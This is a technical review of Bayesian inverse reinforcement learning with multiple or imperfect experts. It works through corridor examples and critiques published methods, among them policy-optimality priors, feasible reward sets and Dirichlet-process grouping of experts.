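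The next step connects policies to rewards. Let V_r^π(s) be the expected return from state s under policy π, and V*_r(s) the best possible return. The loss of a policy is its largest shortfall in any state:

ℓ_r(π) = max_s [V*_r(s) − V_r^π(s)]

The rewards for which π is ε-optimal form the set

R_ε(π) = {r : ℓ_r(π) < ε}

If ε were known, the model would divide all probability among the rewards in this set, in proportion to a prior measure on rewards, for which ψ is the natural choice:

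P(r | ε, π) = ψ(r) / ψ(R_ε(π)) for r in R_ε(π), and 0 for every other r

Since ε is unknown, the analyst states a prior β, where β([0, ε]) is the probability that the expert's policy is ε-optimal. Averaging over ε and over the possible policies gives the posterior for the reward:

P(r | d) = ∫ [∫ P(r | ε, π) dβ(ε)] p(π | d) dπ

To compute this, one draws K policies from p(π | d), lists finitely many candidate rewards, and calculates the loss of every policy under every reward. As ε grows, R_ε(π) changes only when ε passes one of these losses, so the inner integral becomes a short sum.

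### Two policies and three rewards

Suppose the expert steps right from cell 3 and again from cell 4, and then the recording stops. Policy A steps right in every cell. Policy B does the same except in cell 5, where it steps left, so it moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5. Both fit the data perfectly, and we take them as the two sampled policies. There are three candidate reward functions, equally probable under ψ. The first gives 1 only in cell 5, the second gives 1 only in cell 1, and the third gives zero everywhere.

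If the reward is in cell 5, policy B collects it only every second step. Its return from cell 5 is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26 instead of 10, a loss of 4.74. If the reward is in cell 1, both policies have a loss of 9, because their return from cell 2 is 0 and the optimal return is 9.

If β is exponential with a mean of 5, it puts probability 0.61 on ε below 4.74, 0.22 on ε between 4.74 and 9, and 0.17 on ε above 9. Under policy A, the right-end and zero rewards share the probability equally when ε is below 9, and all three rewards share it equally when ε is above 9. The right-end reward therefore gets 0.83/2 + 0.17/3 = 0.47. Under policy B, only the zero reward qualifies when ε is below 4.74, so the right-end reward gets 0.22/2 + 0.17/3 = 0.17.

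| | Reward in cell 5 | Reward in cell 1 | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of policy A | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Loss of policy B | 4.74 | 9 | 0 |
| Probability given A | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Probability given B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Average of A and B | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

The printed formula needs two corrections before it is used in code. It omits the division by K, and because it evaluates R_ε(π) at the lower end of each interval, the definition of R_ε(π) needs ≤ instead of <. With <, the first interval in this example contains no reward functions, and the calculation divides by zero.

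### Rewards that make every policy optimal

The zero reward has the highest posterior probability in this example. No policy loses anything under it, so it belongs to every R_ε(π). In any other example, a reward with the same prior probability can at best match its posterior probability, however many demonstrations there are. A softmax model with c = 1 and the same two steps gives 0.71 to the right end and 0.25 to the zero reward, because it assumes that an expert with a zero reward would move at random. The policy optimality prior doesn't assume this, so an expert with a zero reward may do anything, including walking straight to cell 5.

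*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic experts from its framework for a related reason. Its guarantees require experts who receive a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, because this bonus makes the reward identifiable.

Requiring rewards to sum to one excludes the zero reward, but still allows a reward of 1/5 in every cell. It also allows nearly flat rewards, under which every policy is nearly optimal. In the corridor, one could exclude both kinds of reward by scaling each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Such scaling is not enough if rewards also depend on the action, because shaping a zero reward with any potential Φ gives another reward that makes every policy optimal.

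How much harm these trivial rewards do depends on what the inferred reward is used for. The mean reward in the example is 0.32 in cell 5 and 0.06 in cell 1, and its optimal policy still moves right from every cell. Trivial rewards never change the optimal policy for the mean, as long as the environment stays the same. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's argument that the posterior mean's optimal policy may be inconsistent with the demonstration, because the mean averages over many inconsistent rewards. With this prior, however, switching to the most probable single reward would be worse, because that reward is useless here.

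Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call a prior on optimality "more natural to specify". This is true when the loss is measured in minutes on a taxi trip, but ε is measured in units of value, so the analyst has to know the scale of the reward before choosing β. Karlsson used an exponential β with a mean of 0.1, found the model quite sensitive to tuning, and concluded that using it requires knowing how large the values in a domain are.

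The maximum over states causes another problem, because it counts mistakes in states where nobody has watched the expert. Policy B's whole loss comes from its action in cell 5, which is not in the recording. In a large environment, most sampled policies behave badly in some unvisited state, so only trivial rewards give them a small loss. Karlsson counted shortfalls in visited states only. He also replaced the maximum with the square root of the sum of squared shortfalls, which made the algorithm's behaviour easier to observe. An average over the states where trips begin would be closer to what the dispatcher has in mind.

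### How many policies to sample

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the error that comes from using K sampled policies instead of the full posterior. For a finite set of candidate rewards with values between 0 and 1, the expected error of the estimated value function, in the state where it is largest, is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.70, which is 3.5 per cent of the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

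The proof has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. The proof applies this inequality to one fixed state but then states the result for the largest error over all states. That step needs a union bound: the chance that at least one of n states has a large error is at most n times the limit for a single state. With this correction, the bound becomes

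(2 + ½√(ln K + 2 ln n)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

For K = 10,000 and γ = 0.95, it is 0.75 with 5 states and 0.88 with 1,000, so the gap makes little practical difference. A bound that holds for all N candidate rewards at once has nN in place of n.

The theorem covers only simulation error. Its bound does not depend on the number or length of the demonstrations, so it is 0.70 whether the expert took one step or a million. After one step the posterior is very wide, and sampling it accurately does not narrow it.

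### The comparison on the chain

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared their two models on a chain of five states with γ = 0.95. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that explored at random one per cent of the time, so it did not follow a softmax policy. In tests with a single task and longer demonstrations, the policy optimality model consistently outperformed an imitator, while the softmax model converged slowly. The imitator already had enough data to do rather well, and the paper shows the sizes of the differences only in graphs.

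These tests compare two sampling algorithms more than two assumptions about experts. The policy optimality model drew policies that already fit the demonstration. The softmax model drew rewards from the prior without using the demonstration, which works badly when demonstrations are long, regardless of how well the softmax describes experts. A fairer test would have given the softmax model a Metropolis-Hastings sampler. The policy optimality model also took longer per sample, by a constant factor, because it had to calculate losses.

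### Whether the tasks inform each other

The multitask version of the algorithm draws a population of policies and a reward distribution ψ from the hyperprior η. It then draws a policy for each task m from the posterior given d_m, and repeats both steps K times. But it never weights the populations by how well they explain the demonstrations, so the average result for each task over many draws depends only on that task's demonstration, as it would if the tasks were fitted separately.

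Suppose the experts come from one of two equally probable populations. In one, 90 per cent of experts always step right and the rest always step left. In the other, only 10 per cent always step right and the rest always step left. After expert 1 steps right, the probability that expert 2 will do the same should rise from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but under the printed algorithm it stays at 0.50. Weighting each drawn population by the product of the probabilities of d₁, …, d_M under that population would fix this. The algorithm for the softmax model includes such a weight, so its absence here may be an oversight.

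Even with this correction, we would learn nothing about ψ from the experts' behaviour if η draws ψ independently of the population of policies. The demonstrations depend only on the policies, and dividing by ψ(R_ε(π)) makes the reward distribution for each policy sum to one. A ψ that explains the observed policies badly is therefore not penalised, and the posterior over ψ equals the prior. An observer could learn that experts tend to step right, but not that they tend to want what is in cell 5. This is a serious defect if the hierarchical model was chosen to pool rewards.

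Reversing the order would fix this: one could draw r_m from ψ first, and then a policy with probability proportional to p(π) exp(−κ ℓ_r(π)), where κ is the rate of the exponential prior (1/5 in the example). A demonstration could then inform the policy, through it the reward, and finally ψ. The zero reward would also lose its advantage, because it would no longer favour any policy over another. If all 32 deterministic policies in the corridor were equally probable under p(π), two steps to the right would give probabilities of 0.47 to the right end, 0.24 to the left end and 0.29 to the zero reward. However, every reward would need a normalising constant, which requires a sum or integral over all policies.

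Karlsson's implementation fits each expert separately and then averages the inferred rewards. In noughts and crosses, he simulated three experts who each ignored some features of the board. The policy for the averaged reward scored higher than the policies inferred from the individual experts. He also reports an improvement over the experts' own policies in a random environment with 20 states. This is weak evidence because the experts' rewards were the true rewards, which averaged 0.05, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.

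### Experts who appear in several groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) also infer policies first in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent in a group pursues its own intrinsic reward plus a multiple of its companions' average reward. This multiple, the altruism level, is negative for an agent that wants to harm the others. Observing an agent in a single group may not show whether it helps because it cares about the others or because helping increases its own intrinsic reward.

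An agent's reward and altruism level stay the same in every group, so evidence from one group helps with inference about another. Changing an agent's companions also changes the outcomes of its actions, much as a new environment would. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups and plays a softmax equilibrium, its altruism level can be identified exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant.

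They give each reward the weight P(r) exp(−κΔ), where Δ measures how far the policy is from optimal, and use this weight in place of the sets R_ε(π). An exponential β gives the same form if we omit the division by ψ(R_ε(π)), because the probability that ε exceeds Δ is exp(−κΔ). Strictly, each policy needs its own normalising constant, but they treat these constants as equal. In their simulated games, the constants typically varied by less than 20 per cent between sampled policies.

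Their preferred Δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the softmax policy for the action values of the agent's own policy, summed over states, rather than a loss of value. For policy A in the corridor, with c = 1, Δ is 1.34 for the reward in cell 5, 4.56 for the reward in cell 1 and 3.47 for the zero reward. With κ = 1 and equal prior probabilities, their posterior probabilities are 0.86, 0.03 and 0.10, respectively. The zero reward has a low probability because its softmax policy is random and policy A is not. This Δ solves the problem of trivial rewards, but it does so by using the softmax as the standard of good behaviour again.

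The experiments used random games with 512 states, each played by three agents from a pool of four. The methods received 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. Random guessing would produce an altruism error of 1.

| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group | Seconds, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies first, divergence from softmax | 0.024 | 0.352 | 384 |
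| Policies first, loss of value | 0.392 | 1.431 | 684 |
| Direct softmax posterior | 0.040 | 0.059 | 6,200 |

With four groups, inferring policies first was somewhat more accurate than the direct softmax posterior and about 16 times as fast, but with one group it was much less accurate. The choice of Δ mattered more than the choice of approach. The loss of value, which is closer to the original idea, did badly, though both versions of it included a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The simulated agents followed softmax equilibria, which favours the divergence and the direct posterior. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether either measure captures human irrationality.

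In a simulated kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, the altruism error was 0.008 using all three pairs and 0.076 using only one. The prior on rewards still mattered a great deal. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made it nearly uniform in the random games, the inferred intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. Their printed sampler also adds the gradient of Δ where it should subtract it, so an implementation needs the opposite sign.

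### Experts with a declared limit on their loss

Instead of a distribution β, the analyst might state an upper limit ε_m on the loss of each expert and keep every reward that respects all the limits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study this approach for experts who share one reward but differ in skill. The feasible reward set is

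{r : ℓ_r(π_m) ≤ ε_m for every m}

They define the loss as an average over starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ, and require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. The limits then become linear constraints, which standard software can handle. The result is a set of rewards without probabilities, and adding an expert can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that adding imperfect experts to an optimal one can shrink the set considerably, although estimating the set then requires more data than with the optimal expert alone. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues do not require an optimal expert.

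They prove two guarantees, both on the condition that the limits do not exclude the true reward. The first says that if some mixture of the experts is almost optimal and has a low limit, every reward in the set makes the truly optimal policy nearly optimal. The second allows every expert to be poor. It requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some expert has an actual loss close to the declared limit and would exceed that limit if the wrong reward were true. Much of the information therefore comes from the limits. In the corridor table, a limit of 5 for policy B keeps the reward in cell 5, but a limit of 4 leaves only the zero reward.

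Flat rewards always remain feasible, so the analyst still has to choose a reward from the feasible set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the reward under which the experts outperform a poor baseline policy by the largest margin. Another option is the average of all feasible rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives simple formulas for this average for a single expert.

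The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one version, the first expert knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each expert knew one portal that no other expert knew. The baseline fitted one reward to all the experts with a softmax-like model. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

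| Experts | Method | 1 expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Softmax-like | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Softmax-like | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second version, no expert came close to optimal, but together they revealed nearly all the information needed. The softmax-like model hardly improved, because it treats frequent actions as good ones and most experts missed most of the portals. But the baseline used c = 1 for every expert instead of estimating it, which weakens the comparison. The measure is also weak, because a flat reward would get a perfect score of 0. The value lost under the true reward would have been a better test.

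A second experiment avoids the problem with flat rewards. Five simulated experts each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the other four. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues trained a small language model on these demonstrations to score responses, and measured how often it scored a correct response higher than one with at most one error. The rate rose from 0.637 with one expert to 0.752 with five. The baseline averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a flat reward would give.

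In practice, nobody may know the limits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. The method also depends on the experts sharing a reward. If one expert always steps left in the corridor, another always steps right, and the analyst declares both optimal, the only feasible reward that depends on the state alone is the same in every state.

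## Grouping experts who pursue the same reward

Experts who head for opposite ends of the corridor cannot share a reward, but each may share one with other experts. A Gaussian population prior fits this case badly because it pulls every estimate towards an average reward that no expert pursues. Its variance also has to be large enough to cover both groups, so an observer learns little about one expert from another in the same group. A prior with groups treats two experts as alike if they belong to the same group and as unrelated otherwise. The observer then has to infer each expert's group and each group's reward.

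### Types of patient

In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) learned such groups from interviews with pregnant women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage, and women weigh these risks differently. In place of a reward, each woman has a utility, which is a number, for each complete outcome, such as a healthy baby after an early test. There were 108 possible outcomes and interviewers could cover only about 10 an hour, so the aim was to use earlier patients' answers as a prior for the next patient.

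The model assumes that every patient belongs to one of J types and that utilities within a type follow a Gaussian distribution:

ψ(r) = w₁ N(r; μ₁, K₁) + ⋯ + w_J N(r; μ_J, K_J)

Here w_j is the share of patients of type j, μ_j is the type's average utility function, and K_j is its covariance matrix. Patients of the same type are similar but not identical, so the model still pools partially within each type. In simulations, estimates that used the population prior had smaller errors than estimates from a person's own noisy answers.

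The real data came from 51 women, who each rated 22 outcomes by two different methods. Chajewska and Koller fitted models with one, two and three types, and three types scored best for both methods. The score approximates the probability of the data averaged over the model's parameters, so adding types doesn't automatically raise it. But three was the largest number they tried, and 51 women is a small sample. The model also had to learn which features of an outcome interact in each type's utilities. In simulations with two types and up to 100 people, the search always returned the same set of interactions, regardless of which ones had generated the data. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get them right or nearly right.

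A population prior can reduce the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), each question has a patient choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. A program selects the question whose answer should improve its recommendation most, and stops when the expected loss from following the recommendation falls below a threshold. For women whose answers had not contributed to the prior, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter threshold. On a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser threshold and at most 0.015 with the stricter one.

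The program needed fewer questions because its prior already gave a rough estimate of how much patients value each outcome, and because it skipped outcomes that could hardly affect the recommendation. None of this saving came from types. Chajewska and colleagues used a single Gaussian without correlations because the database was too small for a richer model, so an answer about one outcome gave no information about the others.

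### A fixed number of groups

If everyone in a group has exactly the same reward, each Gaussian shrinks to a single point, and ψ gives probability w_j to the reward ρ_j. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fit this model to demonstrations by expectation-maximisation. Their algorithm starts from J random rewards and repeats two steps:

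1. For each demonstration, compute the probability that it belongs to group j, q_mj ∝ w_j P(d_m | ρ_j).
2. Set w_j to the average of q_mj over all demonstrations, and choose the ρ_j that maximises Σ_m q_mj log P(d_m | ρ_j).

The second step is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with weighted demonstrations. Suppose the experts in the corridor form two equally large groups, one for each end, and c = 1. An expert who starts in cell 3 and steps right twice belongs to the right-end group with probability 0.95. This demonstration therefore has a weight of 0.95 in the next estimate of that group's reward and 0.05 in the next estimate of the other group's reward.

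To act for a new expert, the algorithm computes the same probabilities from the new demonstration, averages the group rewards weighted by these probabilities, and follows the optimal policy for the average reward. This policy has the highest expected value, for the same reason as with a posterior mean.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. Five of the twelve demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers allowed five groups, and the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies. The copies did no harm here, but someone had to identify the two experts by hand. In a second test, one person drove a simulated car in four styles, one of which was to collide with all the other cars. Grouping the recordings worked much better than ignoring all earlier drivers, and also better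 than treating every recording as the work of one driver.

This is empirical Bayes, as defined in the first section, because the algorithm picks a single best ψ. With J = 1 it pools completely, and with as many groups as demonstrations it can fit each demonstration separately. The likelihood of the best fit never falls as J increases, so the analyst cannot choose J by comparing likelihoods on the demonstrations used for fitting. The result also depends on the random starting rewards, because the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) therefore starts from a clustering of the demonstrations by their features.

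### Leaving the number of groups open

A Dirichlet process is a prior over distributions whose draws repeat values. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use one as the hyperprior η:

1. ψ ~ DP(α, G₀)
2. r_m ~ ψ
3. d_m ~ the softmax policy for r_m, acting in the environment

The base distribution G₀ is the prior over each group's reward. Choi and Kim use independent normal or uniform distributions for the entries of the reward. The concentration parameter α controls how likely a new group is to appear. Every draw of ψ is a discrete distribution over rewards, so two experts can have exactly the same reward.

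The Dirichlet process model is the limit of a model with J groups as J goes to infinity. In the finite model, the group shares w₁, …, w_J come from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to α/J, each group's reward ρ_j comes from G₀, and each expert joins group j with probability w_j.

Averaging over the unknown shares gives a rule for assigning experts to groups one at a time. If M experts already form groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the next expert joins group j with probability n_j/(M + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(M + α). This rule is called the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who choose between occupied tables and an empty one. The probability of any grouping does not depend on the order in which experts are added, so the experts are exchangeable.

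The expected number of groups is the sum of the probabilities of opening one:

α/α + α/(α + 1) + ⋯ + α/(α + M − 1)

| α | Probability that two experts share a reward | Expected groups, 10 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 15.7 |

As α approaches zero, all experts share one reward, and as it grows without limit, each expert has a separate one. The easiest way to choose α is probably from the first column of probabilities, 1/(1 + α). An analyst who thinks two randomly chosen commuters have an even chance of wanting the same thing would set α to 1. The expected number of groups keeps growing as experts are added, so the prior poorly describes a population known to contain exactly three types.

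### Assigning an eleventh expert

Suppose that seven experts in the corridor want the right end and three want the left end, and that α = 1 and c = 1. Before we observe an eleventh expert, the odds that they join the right-end group, the left-end group or a new group are 7:3:1. To get the posterior odds, we multiply each number by the probability of the expert's demonstration under that group's reward. The new group's reward is unknown, so we average this probability over G₀, which here places a reward of 1 in one of the five cells, chosen at random.

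If the expert starts in cell 3 and steps left twice, the demonstration has probability 0.035 under the right-end reward, 0.697 under the left-end reward and 0.264 on average under G₀. The odds become 7 × 0.035 : 3 × 0.697 : 1 × 0.264, or about 0.25 : 2.09 : 0.26.

| What the expert does from cell 3 | Right-end group | Left-end group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
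| Steps left once | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Steps left twice | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Takes ten steps back and forth between cells 3 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

The expert in the last row probably wants something in the middle of the corridor. A model with two fixed groups would have to assign this expert to one of the ends.

While the group assignment is uncertain, the posterior mean of an expert's reward blends the groups' rewards, much as it would under a Gaussian population. Once the assignment is clear, the estimate depends only on the expert's own group, however large the other groups are.

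### The two sampling updates

The assignments and the rewards are both unknown, so Choi and Kim sample them in turn.

To update an assignment, the sampler takes expert m out of its group and proposes a new assignment from the prior odds. If this opens a new group, the sampler draws the group's reward from G₀. Since the proposal comes from the prior, the acceptance probability is again the likelihood of d_m under the new reward divided by its likelihood under the old one, capped at 1.

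To update the reward of group j, the sampler uses the demonstrations of all its members. The target is

f(ρ_j) = G₀(ρ_j) × the product of P(d_m | ρ_j) over all experts m in group j

The sampler proposes ρ_j + (τ²/2)∇log f(ρ_j) + τε, where ∇log f is the direction in which the posterior increases fastest, ε is random noise and τ sets the step size. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. This update pools the members' demonstrations, because each one affects the reward of the whole group.

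The sampler is slow to open new groups. With ten other experts and α = 1, it proposes a new group once in 11 attempts. If one draw in 100 from G₀ fits the expert's demonstration, a suitable new group appears only about once in 1,100 attempts. Joining an existing group is much easier, so starting with many small groups and letting the sampler merge them should help.

The model also gives every expert the same inverse temperature, so with enough data the sampler will put two experts in separate groups even if they differ only in skill. Giving each expert their own inverse temperature c_m would avoid this.

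### The prior for a new demonstration

After sampling, the groups provide a prior for the next expert:

P(r | groups) = [α G₀(r) + n₁ δ(r − ρ₁) + n₂ δ(r − ρ₂) + ⋯]/(α + M)

Here δ(r − ρ_j) is a distribution that puts all its probability on ρ_j. In the example with eleven experts, this prior gives 7/11 to the right-end reward, 3/11 to the left-end reward and 1/11 to a fresh draw from G₀. Choi and Kim average this prior over all the sampled groupings. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fix the number of groups, so their prior has no fresh draw from G₀ and a new expert's reward must be one of the known rewards.

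To avoid further sampling, Choi and Kim replace G₀ with the single reward that is most probable given the new demonstration alone. This makes a new group look more likely than it is, because the exact calculation averages the fit over rewards drawn from G₀, and the shortcut uses only a reward chosen to suit the demonstration. If only one reward in 100 fits well, the shortcut multiplies the odds of a new group by about 100. The estimate then depends more on the new expert's data and less on the earlier experts.

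### Results on a grid, a highway and a video game

Choi and Kim measured the expected value difference, which is the value lost by acting on the inferred reward, as measured by the expert's true reward. Their separate fits used one demonstration each, because none of the methods was given labels showing which demonstrations came from the same expert. If those labels are known, as they often are, one can pool each expert's demonstrations, and the gain from grouping will be smaller than in these tests.

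The first test used an 8-by-8 grid divided into 16 regions, with three reward functions and 40-step demonstrations. With the fewest demonstrations per reward function, neither the Dirichlet process nor fixed clustering did better than separate fits. With more demonstrations, both outperformed separate fits, and the Dirichlet process did clearly better than fixed clustering with three, six or nine groups.

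Choi and Kim attribute the lack of an early gain to sparse data, which made the grouping unreliable. Small groups also limit the gain, since even a perfect grouping of two demonstrations per reward only doubles the data for each estimate. Additional demonstrations improve the estimate of a group's reward, but not a reward fitted separately to a single demonstration.

In the second test, three simulated drivers drove on a three-lane highway among slower cars. One preferred to drive fast in the left lane and another preferred to drive fast in the right lane, both while avoiding collisions. The third preferred to drive slowly and hit other cars. Each driver gave three demonstrations. The table shows averages over ten data sets, and its last column gives the results for a new demonstration by one of the same drivers.

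| Method | Expected value difference | Groups found | Difference for a new demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| Fixed clustering, up to 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Fixed clustering, up to 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform G₀ | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal G₀ | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The Dirichlet process lost about a third less value than separate fits. Fixed clustering with three groups, the correct number, lost almost nine times as much as separate fits. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it often combined drivers who wanted different things. Choi and Kim attribute this to poor local solutions, which is consistent with the much better result with six groups, where spare groups let the algorithm keep the drivers apart. The comparison is therefore better evidence about expectation-maximisation than about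 fixing the number of groups. A sampler with three fixed groups would have tested the prior more fairly, and might have done as well as the Dirichlet process.

The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three demonstrations from each of four players. One was good at both collecting coins and killing enemies, one only collected coins, one only killed enemies, and one avoided both. The Dirichlet process produced five groups. It put one of the coin collector's demonstrations with the all-round player's, which Choi and Kim count as the only error. It also split the enemy killer's demonstrations between two groups, but these had similar rewards, with the same positive weight on killing enemies and negative weights on coins. Fixed clustering matched the players less well, even after 100 restarts.

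### A reimplementation in 2026

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* applies Choi and Kim's model to a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects. The reward is a weighted sum of 16 features that describe the colours of nearby objects. Ten demonstrations came from an expert who liked red and disliked blue, and ten from an expert with the opposite tastes.

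After 500 sweeps through the assignments and rewards, the sampler had sorted all twenty demonstrations correctly. The analysts had set α to 5. Under that prior, twenty demonstrations form about 8.5 groups on average, and the probability of exactly two groups is about 1 in 2,400. The demonstrations were evidently informative enough to outweigh this prior. A value of α near 1 would have described the data better, since two randomly chosen demonstrations came from the same expert 47 per cent of the time.

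The inferred rewards were much less accurate than the grouping. The paper scales the true and inferred weights to length 1 and reports an average distance of 1.355 between them. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so a distance of 1.355 means a cosine of about 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A single reward fitted to all twenty demonstrations did better, with a distance of 1.194 and a cosine of 0.29.

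The text nevertheless describes the weights for red and blue as accurately recovered and the other 14 as near zero. Such weights would have a distance close to 0, so either the description or the reported distance must be wrong. A large distance could arise because the default grid contained no blue objects, so the weight on blue had no effect on behaviour. The inferred rewards might still have produced good policies, but the paper does not report the expected value difference.

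Other runs suggest that the sampler found the perfect grouping partly because it ran for long enough. The table gives the adjusted Rand index after 300 sweeps. This index is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one.

| α | Groups found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

Each value of α had only one run, so the differences may be due to chance. The paper concludes that α = 5 recovers two groups robustly, but the α = 5 run in the table still had three.

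Adding a third expert, who liked black and disliked green, lowered the index to 0.58, and none of the four values of α between 5 and 15 improved it. The grid had no blue objects, so the expert who liked blue and disliked red merely avoided red, and often took the same routes as the new expert. A search through 20 other random grids found one with all three colours, but the index there was 0.48 because the sampler kept merging the expert who liked blue with the one who liked black. No prior over groups can separate experts whose different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Merging them does little harm in the grid where they behave alike, but the shared reward may be wrong for one of them in another grid.

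The paper also divided the demonstrations among several processors. Each processor updated its own copy of the group rewards, and a final step treated two copies as the same group only if their weights agreed to within one millionth. Random updates soon made the copies differ by more than that, so the program counted one group several times. After 100 sweeps, the index was 0.80 with one processor, 0.14 with eight and 0.035 with sixteen. Using eight processors made the program 4.8 times faster.

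The suggested remedy is to assign experts to groups in parallel but update each reward in one place. This would keep the groups intact, but assigning experts simultaneously would still be an approximation, because the assignments are not independent when the prior odds of joining a group depend on its current size. An exact parallel method could sample the groups' shares explicitly, since the assignments are independent once the shares and rewards are fixed.

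### Subgoals within one demonstration

An expert's aim can also change during a single demonstration. Suppose an expert walks from cell 3 to cell 5 and then back to cell 1. It steps right from cell 4 on the way out and left on the way back. If we assumed a single reward, we would infer that the expert doesn't care which way it goes from cell 4.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) handles this by grouping individual steps instead of whole demonstrations. Each group has a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward, and every other state has zero reward. The prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process, and the sampler alternates between assigning steps to subgoals and choosing a state for each subgoal. In the corridor example, the rightward steps would belong to the subgoal in cell 5 and the leftward steps to the subgoal in cell 1.

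Michini and How assume that the expert reaches every subgoal, so only visited states can be subgoals. The action values for these states can be computed in advance, so the sampler never has to plan again. On a 20-by-20 grid, this preparation took 15.3 seconds and each iteration took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds per iteration for a single-reward Bayesian method. In their derivation, the update for a subgoal adds the probabilities of its steps, but the model requires their product.

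In one experiment, the demonstrator visited four subgoals and returned to the start. The method found all four subgoals, while three single-reward methods failed to reproduce the behaviour. The experiment measured success by how often the inferred policy matched the demonstrator in the recorded steps. A model with more groups can always match these steps more closely, so a test on new demonstrations would have been more convincing.

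The model ignores the order of the steps, so it can find that someone visits a shop and an office, but not that the office comes first. Michini and How suggest following the subgoals in the order in which they appeared in the demonstration. With several experts, each subgoal could be shared by some of them, but the experiments did not test this.

### Grouping by behaviour first

All the methods so far group demonstrations by how well a common reward explains them. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) instead groups demonstrations before inferring any rewards. A neural network first converts each demonstration into a list of numbers. It is trained to place two slightly altered versions of one demonstration close together and different demonstrations far apart. A clustering algorithm then finds groups without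 the number of groups being set in advance. Finally, a standard method infers one reward for each group.

They tested this on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations for each goal. The table shows the normalised mutual information between the inferred groups and the true goals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The two comparison methods were given the number of goals, and Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together, was also given some labelled demonstrations.

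| Robot | Goals | k-means clustering of the raw data | Ess-InfoGAIL | Behaviour first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

For Pusher and Hopper, simple clustering was already perfect, so the new method's advantage comes from the other three robots.

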